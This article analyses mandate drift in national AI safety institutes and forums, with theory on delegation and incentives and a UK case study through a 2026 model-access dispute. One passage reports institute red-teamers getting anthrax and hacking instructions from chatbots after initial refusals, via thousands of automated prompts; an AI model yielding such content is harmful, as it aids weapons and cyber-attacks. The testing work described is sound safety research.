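# Mandate drift in AI safety institutes and multilateral forums

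## What a mandate is, and what AI safety institutes and forums were set up to do

Mandate drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from the tasks its founders gave it. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization have decades of history in which to look for it, while the bodies that work on AI safety are much newer. Between 2020 and 2026, governments set up AI safety institutes, which are technical bodies that study and test advanced AI systems, and several international forums on AI. Many started with wide remits, and several now work mainly on testing models or on standards.

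Many international organisations have widened over time, and several AI institutes narrowed because a government ordered it. The idea that broad bodies tend to narrow as they age therefore needs testing case by case.

### Mandates and how they change

A mandate is the tasks and subjects that a body has authority to work on under a treaty, a law, a ministerial decision or a mission statement. A body's working mandate is what it spends its staff, money and meetings on. The two can differ from the start, and a body can also move away from its mandate while the founding text stays the same.

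Narrowing a mandate means dropping functions or subjects from it. In 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce had three jobs: research and testing on AI safety, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. When ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, the institute kept only the safety work. The other two jobs stayed in the science ministry, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding text.

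Widening, which critics often call mission creep, means adding functions or subjects to a mandate. In 2024, Singapore's government widened the mandate of its Digital Trust Centre, a research body it had funded since 2022, by designating it the country's AI safety institute. It is less clear whether the centre's working mandate also widened. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found too little public information to tell whether the centre had become a body of the new kind.

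The other distinction is between imposed and gradual change. Imposed change is ordered by a government or the member states. Gradual change builds up through funding, staffing and routine, without a formal decision. Suppose an institute is asked to test for cyber-attacks, biological weapons and biased outputs. If cyber specialists are the easiest to hire, and companies are most willing to share models for cyber tests, the institute may have become a cyber-testing body after five years, although no minister chose that.

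A consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, shows how much easier it is to see an imposed change than one that members make themselves. NIST founded it in 2024 so that companies, universities and others could advise on measuring AI safety, and it grew from about 200 members to about 280. NIST later dropped "safety" from the name and changed the scope, on a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Until then, NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026. NIST announced the relaunch and gave a reason for it. If members had already stopped working on some subjects before the relaunch, outsiders would have had no way to notice.

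### The first institutes and their functions

Britain provided the model for AI safety institutes. Its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and made it a permanent institute in November, during the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month. According to the US Commerce Department, its agency NIST set up the institute at President Biden's direction. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave" and compare them with similar bodies in the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore.

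Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared three traits: they were technical government bodies, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. None was in charge of AI policy as a whole either. The researchers think these limits helped by keeping the institutes small, expert and out of political fights. The limits also matter for any claim of drift, because an institute cannot have lost a power to regulate, or a responsibility for AI and jobs, that it never had.

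The British founding text contains the fullest early list of tasks. The UK government gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and three initial functions: evaluating advanced systems, driving foundational safety research, and exchanging information with policymakers, companies, academics, other countries and the public. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post by Variengien and Martinet on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the same three functions for institutes in general. Araujo and colleagues instead divide the work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation central to all three. Research produces the tests, standards turn them into shared methods, and using the same tests gives governments common terms when they cooperate.

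Together, the lists cover five functions: evaluation, research, standards, information exchange and international coordination. No institute gave them equal weight, even in 2024. Britain's institute had published substantial evaluation results and open-sourced its testing software, Inspect, but official standard-setting stayed with the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The American institute had detailed testing plans and a draft guide on managing the misuse of powerful models, and it was part of an agency that works mainly on standards. Japan's institute said it would do no research and development of its own. It planned to draw on other institutes' tests, survey the field, and help Japanese business guidelines fit with NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

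The founding remits differed, and they were open to change. The British text lists four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that criminals or weapon-makers could use; effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and harm to democracy; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of human control. The government expected the list to grow and left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission. A new project is therefore weak evidence of drift, while the lasting disappearance of one of the four areas would be much stronger evidence.

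### Evaluations, standards and binding rules

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks, count how many it completes, and then try to get around its refusals. The British government said explicitly that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for release, that its institute would not designate any system as "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions.

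A standard is an agreed written method or requirement that others can adopt. It might specify how to run the hacking test so that two laboratories get comparable results. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means turning the guideline into something that organisations act on and are often required to follow. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization usually do both, but slowly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that standards can put regulation into practice, give companies clear guidance and provide a baseline for comparing evaluations. Most standards remain voluntary until a law refers to them, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects future AI regulation to do so.

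A binding rule obliges a developer to do something and gives an authority the means to enforce it. The European Union's AI Act contains such rules, and the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them for the makers of general-purpose models. The office can request information and apply sanctions. It is the only one of the seven bodies in the 2024 comparison with these powers, although it also has a safety unit that does work like an institute's. The EU's codes of practice fall between a standard and a binding rule. A company may decline to follow a code, but it must then prove that it complies with the Act in a more burdensome way.

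A worrying test result can stop a release only if a rule ties the result to a consequence. Araujo and colleagues write that a test should lead to predefined actions, depending on whether the model passes. A testing institute cannot supply that rule alone. It has to come from the developer's own policy or from a law, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Britain had passed no law requiring evaluations by early 2026. The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. When it announced new testing agreements that month, CAISI described the product improvements that such agreements encourage as voluntary.

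In these two countries, institutes need the developer's permission even to test a model before its release. This permission is called pre-deployment access. Press reports in 2024 claimed that some companies had withheld it from the British institute, but the institute denied this. Government status gives an institute some leverage because a company that refuses access may invite legislation, but only as long as companies believe that legislation might come.

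### Who decides and who pays

Institutes are only one of the kinds of body at issue, and the kinds differ mainly in who delegates tasks to them. Political scientists call the government or member states that delegate the tasks the body's principal. The principal can change the body's budget, leadership or remit.

| Kind of body | Who decides what it works on | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | A minister or parent agency in one country | That country's government |
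| Network of institutes | The member institutes and their governments, by agreement | Each government, for its own institute |
| Summit series | The host shapes the agenda; the attending governments negotiate any declaration | Mainly the host |
| Treaty-based organisation | Member states, through a governing body and within the treaty | Member states' dues, often with voluntary contributions on top |

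A minister can redirect an institute with a single announcement. A summit series can change course just as quickly because each host brings its own priorities. By mid-2024, France had already remodelled the next AI Safety Summit as an "AI Action Summit". Amending a treaty takes far longer, but members of a treaty-based organisation can still shift its working mandate through the projects they choose to fund.

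The network of institutes started with the loosest remit of all. Ten countries and the European Union backed it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in a statement about advancing the science of AI safety and making the institutes' approaches compatible. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms for working together. It is therefore hard to say what would count as drift from the network's mandate.

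### Five places to look for drift

Evidence of drift can appear in five places: a body's founding text and name, the functions it performs, the risks it covers, its money and staff, and its access or authority. Evidence from these places can conflict. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares how countries govern advanced AI, also uses several criteria to assess their research capacity, including a national institution, dedicated funding, published risk reports and participation in joint evaluations.

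A body's publications and partners indicate what functions it performs. These functions should be compared with the body's own remit, because a lack of laboratory research means something different for the Japanese institute than it would for the British one. An institute's account of itself also calls for some care. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, UK AISI wrote that there had been "no playbook" for such a body, and it put evaluations of dangerous capabilities first among its achievements. That suggests where the emphasis lay, but it does not show how staff divided their time.

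An institute can keep the same functions while the risks it covers change. If it used to run twenty evaluations a year on bias, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and now runs twenty on cyber-attacks alone, its scope has narrowed considerably, but a count of evaluations would not show this. Published reports are an imperfect guide to such changes because governments withhold some security findings.

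Budgets and staffing are harder to fake than a mission statement, but the figures are seldom comparable. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million until 2030 for the British institute and $10 million for the American one, but the American figure covers only 2024/2025. The British founding text describes the £100 million as an initial investment in the taskforce. It promises the institute annual funding equal to the taskforce's 2024–25 budget until the end of the decade, provided the institute can show that it still needs the money. A breakdown of spending by risk would be even more useful, but none of these figures provides one.

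An institute's access and authority determine how thoroughly it can evaluate models. Variengien and Martinet distinguish black-box access, in which testers send prompts and read the answers, from white-box access, in which they can also examine the model's internal workings. They warn that black-box access may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. The EU AI Office has a legal guarantee of access to models, while institutes elsewhere mostly rely on companies' goodwill. An institute could keep its name, budget and list of risks and still become much less useful if companies began to hand over models a week before release instead of two months.

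An institute's name is the easiest thing to check, but a new name does not by itself prove that the work has changed. It can signal what ministers want. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on terminology, uses the British institute's move from "safety" to "security" in 2025 to argue that the two words are not interchangeable. However, the institute's founding text already covered both, and its definition of AI safety included deliberate harm. Sometimes a name changes for reasons unrelated to the body. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that a presidential order to rename AI "super intelligence" is changing communications and digital systems at NASA. CAISI's name has changed in the same way, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes the centre, almost word for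 word, as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research.

A government can also restrict an institute's work without changing its name. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House was reining in the testing unit, which was still called CAISI at the time.

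## Explanations of why mandates narrow or widen

Unlike an imposed change, a gradual one has no obvious cause. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why an organisation's work shifts, and six of these could apply to AI institutes and forums. One of the six, bureaucratic expansion, predicts widening. The other five can explain narrowing, and some can also explain widening.

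The word "drift" has another meaning in political science. Jacob Hacker, and later Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, used it for rules that stay fixed while changing circumstances alter their effects. Drift in this sense would occur if a law required an institute to test every model before its public release, and developers then started using their strongest models in-house for a year before releasing them. The institute would still do everything the law requires, but its tests would come a year after people began to rely on the models. It would be mandate drift if the institute stopped testing for some of the risks listed in the law.

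### Control by principals

A body's work may change because its principal wanted it to. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act on a principal's behalf. The principal must be able to revoke the authority. The power to dismiss someone is not enough to make a body that person's principal. The US Congress can impeach a president, but it is the president's principal only where it has granted the president authority, for example to write environmental regulations.

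If this explanation is right, a dated decision by an identifiable person or body should come before the change in the work, and that decision should follow a change in who governs or in what the member states want. Such decisions can narrow or widen a mandate. Scholars of the IMF use the term "mission push" for new tasks that powerful members press on an organisation.

Principals never fully control their agents. Hawkins and colleagues use "agency slack" for independent action that the principal does not want. It can be shirking, when the agent minimises its effort, or slippage, when the agent moves policy towards its own preferences. They also distinguish discretion from autonomy. A principal grants discretion on purpose, by setting a goal and letting the agent choose the steps, as the British government did when it let its institute adjust its activities within its mission. Autonomy is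 the scope for independent action that remains after the principal has set up monitoring and sanctions. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results. A loosely worded remit therefore does not show that a body can act independently.

*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) examined sixteen United Nations institutions and found slack where staffing rules favoured the agent and the agent also had either wide access to third parties or both extensive delegation and a vague mandate. A vague mandate did not produce slack by itself in either case. The result may not apply to national institutes, where a single minister can intervene much faster than a group of member states.

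Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, object that principal-agent analysis cannot predict what an organisation will do with its freedom without a prior account of what the organisation wants. Hawkins and colleagues do not really dispute this, writing that the framework assumes no particular preferences and that specific theories have to supply them. So control by principals explains imposed changes well, but explaining gradual changes also requires a theory of why an agent would move one way and not another.

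### The multitask problem

One reason mandates change is that funders can see some results more easily than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when a job has several parts, rewarding one part also draws attention away from the others.

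In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on measured results. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and the worker does some of both, the best rate for the bonus is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on each task gets harder for the worker. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete for time, so that effort on one makes the other harder, and negative if the tasks help each other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the error in the measurement. If the tasks compete, the best bonus shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and it can fall to zero or below.

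Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose job is worthless without qualities nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's effort away from those qualities, so the best contract is a fixed fee. This result depends on their assumption that people will willingly do some work without a bonus.

Their theory is mainly advice on how to avoid the distortion. A funder who followed it would not reward an institute for visible results alone. Mandates drift when funders do so anyway. They may do it because a minister has to defend the budget every year and a count of completed tests is easy to present.

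A simplified example, which is not Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model, shows how large the effect could be. An institute splits its time between testing (t₁) and work with less visible results (t₂), such as basic research or advice to ministers, so that t₁ + t₂ = 1. The value to the public is 2√t₁ + 2√t₂, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before. The best choice is an equal split, which gives a value of about 2.83.

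If funders see all the value of testing but only a quarter of the value of the other work, an institute that wants to please them maximises 2√t₁ + 0.5√t₂. It moves time into testing until the last hour on each task earns the same credit, when 1/√t₁ = 0.25/√t₂. Testing then takes 94% (16/17) of its time, and public value falls by 14% to 2.43.

Better reporting on the less visible work would change this quickly:

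| Share of the other work's value that funders see | Time spent on testing | Public value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.00 | 29% |
| A quarter | 94% | 2.43 | 14% |
| Half | 80% | 2.68 | 5% |
| Three quarters | 64% | 2.80 | 1% |
| All | 50% | 2.83 | 0% |

Going from a quarter to a half removes almost two thirds of the loss. Reporting also takes time, but even if it used 5% of the institute's working hours, public value would still be 2.62.

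These numbers depend on several assumptions. The institute has a fixed amount of time, so more of one task means less of the other. It cares only about credit from its funders. If its staff weighted credit and public value equally, testing would take 72% of their time and the loss would be under 3%. The loss also depends on diminishing returns. If every hour were worth the same on either task, the institute would drop the less visible work entirely and the public would lose nothing.

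Finally, the example treats the tasks as separate. Research often produces the tests, as Araujo and colleagues point out, so an institute that stopped doing research would eventually have worse tests to show its funders. That gives it a reason to keep some research going, if it looks far enough ahead.

If the multitask problem is causing the drift, staff and money should move towards tasks whose results are easy to count, even if no one orders the change. The shift should be stronger where funding depends on showing results, and it should slow when funders find a way to judge the neglected work.

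Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, which is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A government could do the same by giving testing and research to different bodies. Each body would then have a narrow mandate by design, so counting narrow mandates would be a poor way to judge whether anything had been lost.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Among makers of electronic components, for instance, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales. Firms used outside representatives paid on commission where measurement was easier. This supports the idea that employers take measurement into account, but a government institute with an annual budget is very different from a firm hiring sales staff.

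### Resource dependence

An institute also needs things that its government may not be able to provide. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, start from the fact that every organisation needs outside resources to survive. Whoever supplies them gains some power over the organisation, particularly when few others could supply the same thing. The book's case studies include American defence contractors, which depend heavily on one government.

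A testing institute's scarcest resource may be the models it tests. The companies that own them are not its principals, because they did not grant its authority and cannot revoke it. Hawkins and colleagues expect such third parties either to lobby the principal or to influence the agent directly. A company may influence an institute without trying, because the institute's work will tilt towards the tests the company allows.

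Funding can also change an institution's mandate when donors earmark it for particular purposes, as they do with much of the World Health Organization's funding. Specialist staff and computing power matter too.

If resource dependence explains a change, work should grow on subjects for which someone supplies money, data or access, and it should change soon after a supplier changes its terms. Bodies with many suppliers, or with a legal right to what they need, should be less affected. If the EU AI Office, which has a legal right of access, narrowed in the same way as institutes without one, lack of access would be a poor explanation. A government budget cut is harder to interpret because the government is both principal and supplier, so the cut fits either explanation unless documents show what ministers intended.

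Suppliers can widen a body's work as well as narrow it. A new donor may bring a new interest, or a company may open up a kind of model or data that it previously kept closed.

### Depoliticisation

Disagreement among a body's own members can hold it back. *Asserting expertise and pledging technical solutions* (Louis and Maertens, 2021) describes how international organisations respond to such disagreement by presenting their work as outside politics. An organisation first limits its role to supplying expert knowledge. It then interprets a problem in technical terms and offers technical solutions, which leaves the political causes out of the discussion.

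In an interview that Rinaldi (2022) published as *Why International Organisations Hate Politics*, Maertens gave the example of an online course that UN bodies produced for peacekeepers. States disagreed about what peacekeepers should do to protect the environment, partly because new duties would affect what equipment they had to bring. The course made the individuals who took it responsible for acting, so the organisations could avoid the dispute about what states should require. She also mentioned the Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme adopted to challenge the habit of judging development by national income alone. The index still reduces development to one number, and the weighting of its parts is debatable.

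An AI forum's mandate could narrow to technical measurement because governments that cannot agree on who should control the most powerful systems may well agree on how to measure a system's error rate. After a few meetings, the measurement group may be the only one with results to report.

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore argue that experts have more authority the further they seem to stand from politics, which suggests why staff might welcome depoliticisation. Louis and Maertens treat depoliticisation as deliberate in some cases and a matter of professional habit in others.

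The depoliticisation explanation predicts that subjects will disappear, or survive only in a technical form, after members have disagreed about them, and that officials will defend the change as neutral or pragmatic. It would not explain why a body dropped a subject its members had never disagreed about. Delay can also sideline a subject. In the long debates over reforming the UN Security Council, Louis and Maertens found members postponing decisions and adding further questions until the original issue lost momentum. A subject can therefore stay on an agenda for years after serious work on it has stopped.

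However, an organisation with a technical image can still do broad work. Staff of the UN Environment Programme described their surveys of war-damaged countries as neutral and science-based, and a director told Maertens that the programme was more accepted because it was "less political". Yet in its 2007 report on Sudan, the programme called for better legislation and for investment in environmental management to support peace in Darfur. Looking technical probably helped it give advice on subjects well beyond pollution. Louis and Maertens list expansion among the purposes depoliticisation can serve.

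### Goal displacement and organisational culture

Methods can also outlast the reasons for adopting them. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of this process, called goal displacement, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy sorts cases into categories and handles them under general rules. It rewards officials who follow those rules carefully with promotion by seniority and a pension. In time the officials come to value the rules for their own sake and struggle to adjust when a case does not fit.

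Barnett and Finnemore apply the idea to international organisations, which they say often tailor their missions to fit a familiar rulebook. They cite an observer of the World Bank who found that the bank kept its existing ways of collecting data and drew up its development goals from the results, rather than choosing goals first and then collecting the data it needed. In another of their examples, the UN came to treat an election as the sign that a mission in a war-torn country had succeeded, and officials held elections even where the evidence suggested that they were premature or harmful. In Bosnia, the vote ratified the ethnic division that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

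Specialisation makes the problem worse, because professional training shapes which issues people notice. Barnett and Finnemore expect the most trouble in organisations with vague missions, little feedback from outside and strong professions. AI institutes plausibly meet all three conditions, since some have broad missions, it is hard to know whether a test prevented any harm, and many staff come from the same few technical fields. But Barnett and Finnemore present these as tendencies and note that a strong culture can also produce good behaviour.

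If goal displacement explains a narrowing, the institute should be putting its methods ahead of its goal. It would keep running a set of tests after they had stopped being very informative, force new risks into the format of the old tests, and begin to describe AI risk as whatever its tests measure. This pattern should survive a change of minister or funder, whereas a shift that a minister had ordered would not. Better reporting would not reverse it either. Unlike staff facing the multitask problem, who may know that the neglected work matters, these staff have stopped seeing it as part of their job.

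Institutes founded in 2023 or later have had little time to develop fixed habits of their own, so goal displacement should explain little of their early changes. The exception is an institute inside an older agency, which may inherit that agency's methods and standards from the start.

### Bureaucratic expansion

Staff can also use their expertise to move into new fields. Barnett and Finnemore describe an older body of work on bureaucratic politics, in which the parts of an organisation bargain over responsibilities, budgets and staff. A new task can bring a department more of each. Pfeffer and Salancik argue that large organisations can better resist outside pressure and have more time to react to threats. A body that feels dependent on one funder therefore has a reason to grow, and growing can widen its mandate.

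Maertens describes, for example, how the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, used its experience of managing camps to claim a role after natural disasters, when the people in need are often not refugees. Annabelle Littoz-Monnet's research on UNESCO and the World Health Organization found that officials linked new subjects to the existing mandate, pointed to their expertise and presented themselves as neutral brokers. With these tactics, an organisation can expand its role considerably before anyone proposes to amend its founding text.

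The clearest sign of bureaucratic expansion is that staff propose a new task before any government asks for it. If powerful members asked first, it is a case of mission push, even if staff welcomed the task. Under bureaucratic expansion, new units should accumulate and old ones should seldom close. Expansion should also be easier in organisations whose members struggle to agree on a veto than in a national institute, where one minister can refuse funding.

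A mandate can widen in one respect while narrowing in another. An institute might persuade its government to let it test for five new risks and hire testers for each, while its research team shrinks because nobody replaces the people who leave. It would then cover more subjects than at its founding but perform fewer functions.

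## The United Kingdom's institute: from safety to security

Britain's institute has had four names since April 2023. The government introduced the latest in February 2025, replacing "safety" with "security". It also removed bias from the institute's remit and added crime, while insisting that the work would not change. The institute's staff has grown since then, and it still studies at least one of the social effects of AI it originally studied. Its most serious setback came in September 2026, when news broke that the White House had asked American companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

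### From taskforce to institute

The body's purpose began to shift before it became an institute. Ministers told the UK Parliament in September 2023 that they had originally wanted the taskforce to help Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI. In June 2023, ministers still described its job as research on safety "while seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of AI in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, a technology investor, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

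The September change of name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk. Its first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), was published the same day and described its mission as building a research group that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. By the time ministers formally took away its other jobs in November, the taskforce had been presenting itself as a risk-testing body for two months.

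The institute had to build its staff almost from nothing. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science ministry had one AI researcher. Less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and it had already begun testing models before their release.

In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", including bias and misinformation. The founding text's research ideas included ways to find bias in training data and to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants can create.

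However, the founding text gave security a special place. The UK government argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. It expected work on social effects to build on existing work by outside groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. A minister who later wanted to make cuts could use this distinction to justify cutting work on bias first.

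### What changed in February 2025

Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024. Seven months later the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department published the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* the same day, and ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. Set beside the founding text, these documents show what happened to each subject:

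| Subject | Founding text, November 2023 | Announcements, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Included | Kept |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Included | Kept in the speech and the letter, missing from the press release |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Ruled out |
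| Persuasion, disinformation and effects on democracy | Included | No decision announced |
| Psychological harm and privacy | Included | No decision announced |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added |

The institute gained a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. This changed the institute's emphasis more than its scope, since its founding text already covered open-source systems. He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly, which makes this testing harder for outsiders to follow.

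In Munich, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the institute's researchers wanted to understand how it could happen. He raised the subject again in his letter to Onwurah. The press release does not mention this risk. It gives weapons, cyber-attacks and crime as examples of the institute's focus, so someone who read only the press release might have concluded that the institute had dropped loss of control too.

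Kyle's exclusion of freedom of speech from the institute's work is harder to interpret, because the founding text had never assigned it that subject. The closest subjects in the text were disinformation and effects on democracy. Kyle may have meant those, or he may only have wanted to reassure people that the institute would not police speech.

The government gave differing accounts of how much had changed. In the press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But the press release also said that the institute would not focus on bias, which the government had promised in 2023 to examine.

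Both accounts could be true if bias was in the institute's remit but received little staff time. In that case, Kyle changed the written mandate to match the work the institute was already doing. The number of people working on social effects before February 2025 would settle the question, but the institute's progress reports give headcounts only for the whole technical team.

In his letter, Kyle said that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. As he described them, neither programme includes the kind of testing that the founding text had planned, in which government scientists would test the most advanced models for bias before their release.

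Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to address these harms, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. The AI Now Institute objected to the security work itself in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It took the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using advanced AI in defence, where the models' vulnerability to cyber-attack could endanger national security.

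The word "security" had also changed meaning. In 2023 the government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers, but Kyle used it to mean protecting the country and its citizens from people who misuse AI, and sometimes from the AI itself. Under the 2023 definition, an "AI Security Institute" would have been a much smaller body than the one he kept.

### The work since the renaming

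On its website, the AI Security Institute divides its technical research into monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and developing solutions. The solutions include better safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it does not). This summary omits bias but includes evaluation, research and information exchange, so the institute has kept its three founding functions.

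The institute's cyber evaluations have attracted a great deal of attention. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. The institute published its findings on the model six days later. In an open letter to businesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, the institute estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months in the recent past.

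The institute also tests models that anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The institute's safeguards research is close to what the founding text described. For a *New York Times* profile, which The Indian Express also ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, but eventually gave them a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The same team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute tells companies about such problems so that they can fix them.

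The institute did not abandon social effects altogether, since it continued to study persuasion. Its researchers ran large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds and published the results in *Science*. The founding text listed persuasion twice, once as a tool for malicious actors and once as a harm to society. Persuasion is easy to present as a security risk because a hostile government could use it, and this may be why the institute kept working on it after dropping bias.

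The institute now has over 100 technical staff, more than three times as many as in spring 2024. Estimates of its funding are hard to compare. The *New York Times* put its government backing at £360 million without giving a period, while *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, said it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. At £66 million a year, the institute would spend the taskforce's original £100 million in about 18 months.

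The institute's growth makes it harder to tell what was lost when its mandate narrowed. If three researchers in a team of 30 study social effects, they are a tenth of the team. If the team grows to 100 and five people study social effects, the institute does more of this work than before, but the share of the team doing it has halved.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) warned that, without a legal framework, the companies might influence how Britain approached the safety of their products. In 2026 the US government interfered with the arrangement.

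Until that September the arrangement had worked well. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing in April. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also had access to Anthropic's Fable before its release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's access "really, really unique" in August.

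On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which it had given to American testers but not to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the Commons on 9 September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

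Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave a fuller explanation that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He said the institute was still in daily contact with the company and that its relationships allowed it to test models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This was only partly reassuring, because the institute finds out whether a model is such a jump by testing it.

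On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. That week, Burnham proposed at the United Nations in New York that the institute play a leading role in AI safety and regulation.

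It is unclear whether the White House request also explains the Mythos 5.1 case. ITPro describes it as a second setback, linked to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy did not always shut the institute out.

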